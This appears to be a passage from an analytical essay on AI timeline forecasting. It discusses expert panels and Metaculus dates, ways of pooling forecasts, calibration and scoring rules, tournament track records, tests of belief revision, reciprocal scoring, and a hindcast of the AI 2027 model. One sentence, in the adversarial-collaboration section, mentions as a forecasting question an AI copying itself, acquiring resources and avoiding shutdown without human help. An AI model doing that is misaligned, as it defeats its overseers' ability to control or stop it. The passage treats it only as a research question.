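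A forecaster's predictions for the next year reveal little about which model they hold. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. It contrasts Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. They could expect similar benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores would translate into real-world effects.

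Forecasters also have to decide how much to trust evidence that their models leave out. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a little weight to the fact that some respected researchers at AI companies still expected automated AI research soon. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies believed AC could arrive by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do believe it must be some evidence in its favor. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how strong the evidence is, and people who build a technology have reasons to be optimistic about it. Lifland also thinks that, outside the model, he and Kokotajlo differ most in their intuitions about coding agents. Kokotajlo feels that the agents' progress is leading to AC in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels that it is slower.

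Sarma and colleagues think differing definitions explain much of the disagreement over AGI, but far from all of it. They note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### AGI dates from a panel and a platform

The best-documented recent dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and *superforecasters* (people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the April and May 2026 round, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. In July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October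 2032 for the "first general AI system". Between 1,800 and 1,900 people had forecast each.

| | Expert panel | Metaculus, weakly general AI | Metaculus, first general AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| What AI must do | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks | Pass a text-only Turing test, do well in two written tests, learn an old video game | Pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car, answer exam questions in many subjects, write programs |
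| Other requirements | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | One system does everything | One system does everything |
| How it resolves | More than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Metaculus applies the criteria | Metaculus applies the criteria |
| Condition | It happens before 2100 | None | None |

The panel's definition requires far more breadth, so a single office job that proves hard to automate could delay AGI for years. Metaculus requires a short list of tasks, although its harder list includes physical work, which the panel's definition excludes. A system could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other.

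The condition also makes the panel's date look earlier than it is. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, and 2050 is the median date only if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%. By 2065 the conditional chance is 75% and the overall chance is about 60%, so the unconditional median would be in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Adjusting for the condition widens the gap between the panel and Metaculus.

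These figures don't show how much of that gap is real disagreement about AI. Another of the panel's questions avoids this problem because everyone forecast the same measurement, METR's 80% time horizon. Experts and superforecasters expected almost the same value for the end of 2026, 3.4 and 3.5 hours respectively. But the median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. Getting from 3.5 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, or five months at one doubling every 131 days. Either both groups expected progress to slow sharply, or they answered the two questions without checking that their answers were consistent.

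A question that resolves by the panel's opinion can also mislead readers. In an earlier round, panelists estimated what share of the panel would agree that a scenario of rapid AI progress best matched the world in 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as the probability of the scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated it as a probability. But a panelist certain that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23% if they expected that share of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The Institute corrected its report, and titotal published an analysis of the error, according to comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

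### What the spread measures

When someone pools several forecasts by averaging their probabilities, the variance of the result has two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within forecasts} + \text{variance between their means}.$$

Suppose one forecaster has a mean of 2030, another has a mean of 2050, and each has a standard deviation of 5 years. The variance within each forecast is 25. Each mean lies 10 years from the pooled mean of 2040, so the variance between them is 100. The total variance is 125, for a pooled standard deviation of about 11 years. Disagreement between the forecasters accounts for four fifths of the pooled variance, and either forecast alone would give a range less than half as wide as the pooled one.

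Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variation across all the panel's questions. Wladawsky-Berger reports that when experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems by 2040, the top quarter gave 81% and the bottom quarter 30%. Even an honest range from a single expert leaves out much of the uncertainty on such a question.

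Surveying thousands of people doesn't remove the disagreement among them. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion, so the 2023 survey's forecast has a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 survey's. Grace and colleagues warn that this narrowing reflects the larger number of respondents and that the respondents' predictions had not converged.

A small spread can also be misleading because, like the agreement between Kokotajlo's three methods, it doesn't reflect errors that the forecasts share. Forecasters may share errors because they read the same sources and one another. In August 2026, Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for the gain from coding uplift than staff surveys implied, partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and another researcher. This may have improved his estimate, but it also brought the two forecasts closer together without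 any new data.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

Suppose one forecaster gives AC by 2030 a 50% chance and another gives it 2%. The average of the probabilities is 26%. The alternative is to average the odds, using the geometric mean. The odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 49, so

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{1}{49}} = \frac{1}{7},$$

or a probability of 12.5%. The same two opinions give answers that differ by a factor of two.

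Averaging odds has the advantage of giving the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are pooled. If both forecasters learn something four times as likely when AC is coming by 2030 as when it isn't, their probabilities rise to 80% and about 7.5%. Averaging the new odds gives 4 to 7, or 36%, and so does updating the pooled 12.5% directly. Averaging probabilities gives 44% if the forecasters update first, but 58% if their forecasts are pooled first.

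The drawback of using the geometric mean of the odds is that one extreme opinion can change the result a lot. If the sceptic says 0.01% instead of 2%, the average probability only falls from 26% to 25%, but the probability given by the geometric mean of the odds falls from 12.5% to 1%. Such a large drop is justified if the sceptic has excellent reasons for the low figure, but not if the sceptic is just overconfident. Adamczewski couldn't use the method on the survey because for almost any year many respondents' curves were practically at 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the pooled probability zero.

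Averaging probabilities lets a minority that expects full automation very late, or never, hold the pooled forecast down for centuries. In the 2023 survey, the averaged forecast for full automation of every occupation does not reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski instead uses the median respondent's probability for each year, which ignores how extreme the outlying answers are, but he has very low confidence that this is an improvement.

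The right way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters differ. If they hold rival theories and at most one is right, averaging their probabilities is appropriate, as it is for a mixture of models. If they have seen different evidence, averaging is not ideal. Two people who start at 50% and each reach 80% from independent evidence should jointly be at 94%, since each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four, but any average leaves them at 80%. AI forecasters mostly share their evidence, so there is little reason to make a pooled forecast more extreme than the individual ones.

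### Weighting forecasters by test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a way to avoid giving everyone equal weight. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows and they don't. For each one they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest value. A statistical test then gives the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. With 20 questions, two invented experts might score as follows:

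| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Half of the answers fell outside B's 90% ranges. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't score well just by giving very wide ranges. B's narrow ranges don't make up for poor calibration, because the calibration scores differ by a factor of several thousand. Experts who score below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

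Judging forecasters by their answers to test questions works best when those questions resemble the real one. For AI timelines, the available tests are about benchmark scores, revenue and other near-term results. They could identify forecasters who are generally overconfident. They probably couldn't show whether to prefer early or late dates for AGI, since Epoch AI found that forecasters who expect AGI early and those who expect it late did about equally well at predicting 2025.

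### Looking for evidence that both sides would accept

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports one that the Forecasting Research Institute organised with 22 participants. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group, who were all experts in the field, and 0.12% in the sceptical group, who were mostly superforecasters.

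The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and that they expected to change their opinions most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or one percentage point of twenty. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of AI severely harming humanity in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%. Severe harm included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. Part of the dispute about 2100 therefore seems to be about how soon the harm would come.

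An example shows why a good question can do so little to narrow a disagreement. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 20% and thinks a certain warning sign has an even chance of appearing by 2030. They would move to 30% if it appeared and 10% if it didn't. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% gives the sign a 5% chance, and would move to 1% if it appeared and 0.05% if it didn't. The gap between them would grow from 20 points to 29 if the sign appeared, and halve if it didn't. The sceptic, who is almost sure the sign won't appear, expects the gap to shrink by about nine points on average, while the concerned person expects it to shrink by less than half a point. People with consistent probabilities expect their own estimates to stay the same on average, so each side expects any narrowing to come from the other.

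METR (2025) and the Institute applied a related method to takeoff. In a pilot survey, 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, under several hypothetical conditions. METR ran the survey because people still disagree about what measurements of AI's research ability imply. Eighteen people are too few to establish what experts believe in general, but conditional forecasts can show whether two people expect different measurements or would draw different conclusions from the same measurements.

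## Calibration when the main event has not happened

In most fields, forecasters earn trust by building a record. AI forecasters have records only on smaller questions, such as next year's benchmark scores. A reader therefore has to decide how far a good record on benchmarks justifies trusting a forecaster about AC.

### Calibration, sharpness and accuracy

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. For dates, about 80% of their 80% ranges should contain the true date. A forecast is *sharp* if its probability is near 0% or 100%, or if its range is narrow. Kokotajlo's three-year range for AC is much sharper than Lifland's range of more than forty years. Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happens, and it depends on both calibration and sharpness.

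Suppose it rains on 60 of 200 days. Ann gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Ben gives 90% on 50 days, and it rains on 45 of them. He gives 10% on the other 150, and it rains on 15 of them. Cara gives 100% on the 50 days when Ben gives 90%, and 0% on the rest.

*Scoring rules* turn such records into numbers. If $p$ is the stated probability of rain and $o$ is 1 when it rains and 0 when it doesn't, the Brier score for one day is $(p-o)^2$. The logarithmic score is $-\ln p$ on a wet day and $-\ln(1-p)$ on a dry one. Lower scores are better under both rules.

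| Forecaster | Calibration | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Perfect | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Ben | Perfect | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Cara | Overconfident | 0.10 | Infinite |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Cara is badly calibrated and still has a much better Brier score than Ann, because she can tell wet days from dry ones. The Brier score splits into parts that show this:

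$$\text{Brier score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{calibration error}.$$

Uncertainty is 0.21 for all three, since it depends only on how often it rains. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates wet days from dry ones, and is 0 for Ann and 0.12 for Ben and Cara. Cara's calibration error adds 0.01 to her score. The logarithmic score penalizes her far more heavily because she gave a zero chance to events that happened.

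Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the chance of rain is $q$ but states $p$ expects a Brier score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2,$$

which is lowest at $p=q$.

### Why one outcome is not enough

In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that AC would arrive by April 2030. If that month passes without AC, he may have been overconfident, or this may be one of the 10% of such forecasts that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets wrong. The outcome alone can't settle which, because a single outcome can refute only a probability of 0% or 100%.

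One outcome can still favour one forecaster over another, though often only slightly. Halstead gave AC a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, and Lifland gave it 50%. AC arriving by then is 1.2 times as likely under Halstead's forecast as under Lifland's, while AC not arriving is 1.25 times as likely under Lifland's. Both forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so they couldn't be scored if a serious one happened.

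Even 20 outcomes can be too few to reveal overconfidence. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 20 independent forecasts at 80%, 16 will come true on average, but the number will fall between 13 and 19 about 96% of the time. A forecaster whose 80% forecasts come true only 65% of the time would also land in that range about 60% of the time, so a test based on it would usually miss the overconfidence.

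Correlation between the outcomes makes this much worse. If any two of $n$ outcomes have correlation $\rho$, they carry about as much information about calibration as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 forecasts and a correlation of 0.3, this is 3. The formula also has a ceiling of $1/\rho$, so a thousand forecasts with the same correlation would be worth only 3.3 independent ones. Questions about AI benchmarks in the same year probably are correlated, because one unexpectedly good generation of models raises many scores at once. A forecaster learns more about their calibration from ten questions spread over ten years than from a hundred about the coming December.

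### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-documented record on AI questions comes from a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 of them experts, many in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

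| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84. The Brier score can't exceed 1, so it hardly separates two forecasts that both missed badly. The logarithmic scores, 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts, separate them more clearly.

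The more the four results share a common cause, the less the table counts against the forecasters. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' a 1 in 500 chance. If unexpectedly good language models produced all four, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely result alone, which is 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The right figure for each group lies between these extremes. Even a 1 in 43 chance suggests that the superforecasters were too sure AI would progress slowly, while the experts' errors could more easily be bad luck.

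Participants expected climate technology to advance faster than it did, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. One group might have been clearly more accurate on a different mix of questions.

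Individual participants comfortably beat a sample of the educated public but did no better than two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not trend extrapolation. This gives some support to models that extend trends, at least over two or three years.

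### Other records on AI questions

The Institute's later Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult competitive-programming problems. The panel forecast a best score of 14%, and AI reached 33%. The benchmark's organisers keep adding new problems, so the two figures may refer to problem sets of different difficulty. The 14% is also a predicted score and not a probability, so judging calibration requires the panelists' ranges as well as their central forecasts. For example, an 80% range of 5% to 40% would have included the result.

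An earlier contest had a similar outcome. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores for the following summer. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be about 13%, but it was 50%. However, progress was slower than they expected on a test of how well image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering.

These misses on language and mathematics all come from a few years of unusually fast progress, so they are far from independent. They are a reason to distrust forecasts of slow benchmark progress that were made before about 2025. Using them to correct today's forecasts is riskier, because forecasters know about the misses and may already have adjusted.

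Older predictions provide a longer but cruder record. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions closely resembled both non-experts' predictions and past predictions that had failed.

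The comparison with non-experts rested on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the public dataset didn't classify people as experts or non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person had reached a prediction, for example by appealing to expert authority. They agreed that this was an error. It doesn't affect the cluster at 15 to 25 years, but that cluster is subject to selection bias, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date. Most of the predictions also came without probabilities. Moravec's forecast of human-level AI by 2010 was wrong, but we can't tell whether he was badly calibrated without knowing how confident he was.

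### From short-range records to long-range forecasts

A reader who trusts a forecaster about AC because of a good record on benchmarks is making three assumptions, each of which can fail on its own: that the record reflects skill, that the skill lasts as the forecast range grows, and that it carries over from measured trends to an event without precedent.

A forecaster's good record may be luck. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines skill as consistently strong performance relative to others, measured over many questions to reduce the role of chance. Few people have forecast enough independent AI questions to meet that standard. A good record can also come from extending the current trend, which anyone could do and which would have matched or beaten most of the tournament's participants. This method works until the trend changes, and takeoff models are mostly about whether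 it will change.

There is little evidence on how accurate forecasts are when they look decades ahead. In a 2019 review for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser explained that old forecasts are hard to learn from because many are too vague to judge, few come with probabilities, and there is usually no simple baseline to show how hard the question was. One of his examples is a forecast from 1980 that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was quite accurate. But it gives no range, so it can't be used to test calibration, and population changes slowly enough that a simple extrapolation might have done as well.

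Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, had better data, from experts who in 1988 and 1997 gave probabilities for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on topics where specialists had shown no advantage over shorter periods. Short-range skill is therefore some evidence of long-range skill, at least within one subject.

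Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that rarely change so that the forecasters had a reasonable chance of success. A person who gives every country a small chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, for example, will be roughly right for decades. AI's abilities, however, change every few months, and forecasters expect the process behind those changes to change too. The study is therefore better evidence that long-range forecasting is sometimes possible than that it is possible for AI.

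The assumption that skill carries over to unprecedented events has the least support. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with their estimates of long-run risks, including the risk from AI. Picking out the most accurate participants therefore wouldn't help a reader decide whether to be more or less worried. Nobody knows which risk estimates are right, so short-range skill may still be useful for long-range questions. Luck may also have hidden a real relationship. If luck accounts for 70% of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and a person's risk estimate would appear as only about 0.16.

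Even perfect short-range forecasts could fail to show whether a forecaster is right about when AC will arrive, because growth curves that match over the next year can lead to AC dates that are years apart. A poor record is somewhat more informative than a good one. Someone who repeatedly expects too little progress over three years can be right about the next ten only if progress later slows, or if AC depends on something the short-range questions didn't measure.

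The next group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030 and add evidence about forecasts made seven or eight years ahead. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Like AC, this question will produce only one outcome.

### What a forecaster's revisions can show

Some checks need no outcome, because they test whether a forecaster's probabilities are *coherent*, meaning consistent with the rules of probability. For example, a forecaster who gives AC by 2030 a 50% chance but expects to say 60% next month should say 60% now. A coherent forecaster will often revise, but can't expect the revisions to raise or lower the probability on average.

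Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a second rule, about the size of revisions. They measure the uncertainty in a probability $\pi$ as $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is highest at 50%. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in the probability over time. For a coherent forecaster,

$$\text{expected movement} = \text{expected fall in uncertainty}.$$

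They illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 3/16$. If the first toss is tails, which happens half the time, the probability falls to 0% and the movement is $0.25^2 = 1/16$. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so the movement is $1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16$. The average of 1/16 and 5/16 is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty because no uncertainty remains at the end.

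A forecaster whose probabilities swing back and forth without becoming more certain has too much movement. Augenblick and Rabin tested for this in more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their movement was 20% greater than the fall in their uncertainty. People who moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others, which suggests a personal habit. In a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal after the researchers removed very rapid price changes.

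These rules can't be applied directly to most timeline forecasts, because forecasters mostly publish median dates, and a coherent forecaster's median can move predictably. Suppose someone gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving in each year, so that their median is always 20 years away. Each year that passes without AGI moves the median one year later. This is coherent, because the forecaster also gave a 3.4% chance that AGI would arrive that year. The probability of AGI by a *fixed* date, however, should stay the same on average. For the date 20 years ahead, it starts at 50%. A year later, there is a 3.4% chance that it is 100% because AGI has arrived, and otherwise it is 48.2%. The average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 50%. The cluster of old predictions that AGI was 15 to 25 years away is therefore not proof of incoherence.

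The rule for the size of revisions can't be applied to forecast dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a coherent forecaster who thinks extreme outcomes are possible. A test therefore needs the variance of each forecast as well as its mean, and a median date provides neither.

The AI Futures Project's medians for AC illustrate the difficulty:

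| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Mid-2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

Both forecasters moved their dates earlier twice in a row. If a second revision is equally likely to go either way, it has a 50% chance of going the same way as the first. The two forecasters share a model and see the same news, so the second forecaster's record adds little to the first's. The group had also moved its dates later during 2025, when it replaced the AI 2027 model. Part of the last change may come from the no-slowdown assumption the group adopted in August 2026.

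Kokotajlo's medians and ranges imply that his probability of AC by the end of 2029 was about 50% in December 2025 and a little under 90% in August 2026, say 88%. If he would have said 70% in April, his movement was roughly $0.2^2 + 0.18^2 = 0.07$, while his uncertainty fell by 0.14, from 0.25 to 0.11. Movement was smaller than the drop in uncertainty, so this series shows no excess movement. It shows rather little, but Augenblick and Rabin prove that a single series can never be strong evidence of too little movement, because a coherent forecaster may happen to receive many small pieces of evidence that all point the same way.

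Excess movement is also hard to establish from one series of forecasts. For a forecast that starts at 50%, they prove that a coherent forecaster's movement will exceed 2.69 no more than 5% of the time, and their numerical work suggests that the true limit is about 1.3. A swing from 30% to 70% adds 0.16, so exceeding even 1.3 would take nine such swings. If forecasters revise only a few times a year, AC may arrive before any of them has made that many. A research group could get an answer sooner by asking many forecasters each month about many fixed dates and events, and keeping every reply.

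Metaculus has a much longer series of forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on its AGI questions have shifted from about 50 years away to about five. A forecaster who expected this shift to continue should have moved to an earlier date at once. The shift doesn't prove that the crowd reacted too slowly, since each year brought new AI systems that few people had foreseen. During 2025 and 2026, the date for the "first general AI system" stayed in the early 2030s. Metaculus also combines the forecasts of whoever takes part, so the date can move when different people join, even if nobody changes their mind.

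Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will change their dates too much after each routine model release and too little after the rare result that is strong evidence. Forecasters disagree about which results are strong evidence about AC, so it is easier to check for this error in one's own forecasts than in someone else's.

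None of these checks can detect a bad model if the forecaster uses it coherently. Someone who starts from a mistaken growth curve and updates it correctly will pass. So will someone who ignores a whole category of evidence, because their revisions look the same as those of someone who never received it.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Some researchers have tried scoring forecasts against other forecasts instead of outcomes. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend adding such measures to forecasting tournaments because feedback on extreme risks is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. They focus on *reciprocal scoring*, in which an organiser divides good forecasters into two groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. A person who expects the other group to work hard and judge well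 should do best by looking for the right answer.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on questions with known answers. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One was told that prizes would go to the lowest Brier scores, another that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third that a lottery would decide. The table gives median errors in standard deviations relative to the lottery group's average, so a more negative number is better.

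| How people won prizes | Error of central forecasts | Error of whole ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring produced central forecasts as accurate as those from ordinary scoring, but its full ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, were slightly and significantly less accurate. This weakness is important for timeline forecasts because the width of the range matters as much as the median. In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen top forecasters estimate how various policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. These effects can't be observed directly because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise.

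Reciprocal scoring fails when the groups share an error. The mathematical argument for it relies on each forecaster receiving an independent and unbiased signal of the truth, which is in doubt for AI. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 had believed that AI had a 60% chance of winning an Olympiad gold by 2025, and had correctly guessed that the others were near 2%. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded them for reporting 2%. The event happened, so 60% was the better forecast, but it would not have been recorded.

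Private knowledge causes a related problem, because forecasters gain nothing by using facts that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams would find most facts. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering something, the chance that they all miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. This reasoning applies to an obscure article in a foreign language, but not to the results of an unreleased AI model, which outsiders have no chance of finding. Karger and colleagues also suggest remedies for laziness and collusion, such as anonymous teams and prizes for well-argued explanations.

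### Consistency checks

A simpler check is to ask a forecaster several related questions and see whether the answers are consistent. The chance of AC by 2035 can't be lower than the chance by 2030. If someone gives AC by 2030 a 60% chance, and superintelligence by 2032 a 70% chance if AC arrives by 2030, then they should give both a 42% chance. If they say 30%, they are open to the sure-loss bets that Ramsey and de Finetti described, and the size of the sure loss measures how inconsistent their answers are.

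Such checks can find real faults. The best-known example in AI forecasting is the 69-year gap between the dates for automating every task and every occupation, although different people answered the two questions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Daniel Paleka and colleagues also found that AI forecasters with more consistent answers tended to be more accurate, as measured by Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Their questions were mostly about ordinary news events, so the relationship may be weaker for questions about AC, where a forecaster can be consistent by applying one mistaken theory to every question.

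Timeline models pass most consistency checks automatically, whether their equations are good or bad. A Monte Carlo simulation takes all its probabilities from the same set of runs, so any run that reaches AC by 2030 also counts as reaching it by 2035. The checks are more useful for the adjustments that forecasters make by hand afterwards, because they can easily lower the chance of AC by one date and forget to change the forecasts that depend on it.

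## Testing a model before its main forecast can be checked

A forecaster can pass every consistency check while using the wrong equations. Finding out whether a model describes the world requires comparing part of it with something observable before AC arrives, such as past progress, a measured input, or an earlier result that the model also predicted.

### What validation can mean

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that nobody can prove that a model of a natural system is true. A groundwater model, for example, needs values for the properties of rock where nobody has drilled, and events outside the model can change the flow. If its prediction fails, the equations or the inputs may be wrong. Even if it succeeds, two errors may have cancelled out, or a quite different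 model may have predicted the same thing. Successful predictions can therefore support a model to some degree but never prove it. AI research is at least as open to outside events as an aquifer, since a new law or a chip shortage could change its pace.

The philosopher Wendy Parker's *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009) proposes asking whether a model is good enough for a stated purpose. The London Underground map is good enough for choosing a train but not for estimating the walk between two stations, and its accuracy about trains is no evidence that it shows walking distances accurately. Similarly, a timeline model may be good enough to show which assumptions matter most, but not to tell whether a milestone will arrive in 2028 or 2030. If a model correctly predicts time horizons for two years while people do the research with some help from AI, that is only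 weak evidence that its predictions will hold once AI does the research alone.

A more basic check is whether the code matches its description. In a 2025 critique of the AI 2027 model, titotal found a mismatch. The write-up of the modellers' preferred method fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to estimate when AI would match the best humans on it. The simulation never used that curve, and instead used a range of dates entered by each forecaster. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the curve gave early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland explained that the curve had informed the dates, and the write-up did list the forecasters' ranges in a table. But a reader who trusted the forecast because the curve fitted well would have been relying on a curve that didn't directly affect the result.

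### Running a model backwards

titotal also produced a hindcast of the AI 2027 model, using its equation for how much AI speeds up software research:

$$v(x) = v_0\left(\frac{v_1}{v_0}\right)^{x}.$$

Here $v_0$ is the speed of research at the start of the simulation in 2025, $v_1$ is the speed when a superhuman coder arrives, and $x$ is the fraction of the progress between those two points that has been made. The model averaged the resulting speed with the speed of progress from computation, which it held at 1. The modellers used only positive values of $x$, but negative values describe the time before the simulation starts.

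Running the model backwards gives an overall speed of AI research of about 0.6 times the reference rate in 2022 and about 1.1 times in 2025. titotal took this to mean that research had become 66% faster in three years, and the rounded figures imply a larger increase. But Jurkovic, one of the modellers, had estimated in the model's write-up that AI assistants made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster in 2022–2024 than it would have been without them.

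The modellers had set $v_0$ at about 1.1 to represent a 10% speed-up from AI, but the equation does not make the speed level off at 1 when AI gives no help. One could interpolate the gain (speed minus 1) instead of the speed. The table compares the two methods for a made-up case in which research speed is 1.1 now and 5 when a superhuman coder arrives.

| Point in time | Interpolating the speed | Interpolating the gain |
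|---|---|---|
| Half the distance into the past ($x=-0.5$) | 0.52 | 1.02 |
| Start of the simulation ($x=0$) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Halfway to a superhuman coder ($x=0.5$) | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Superhuman coder ($x=1$) | 5 | 5 |

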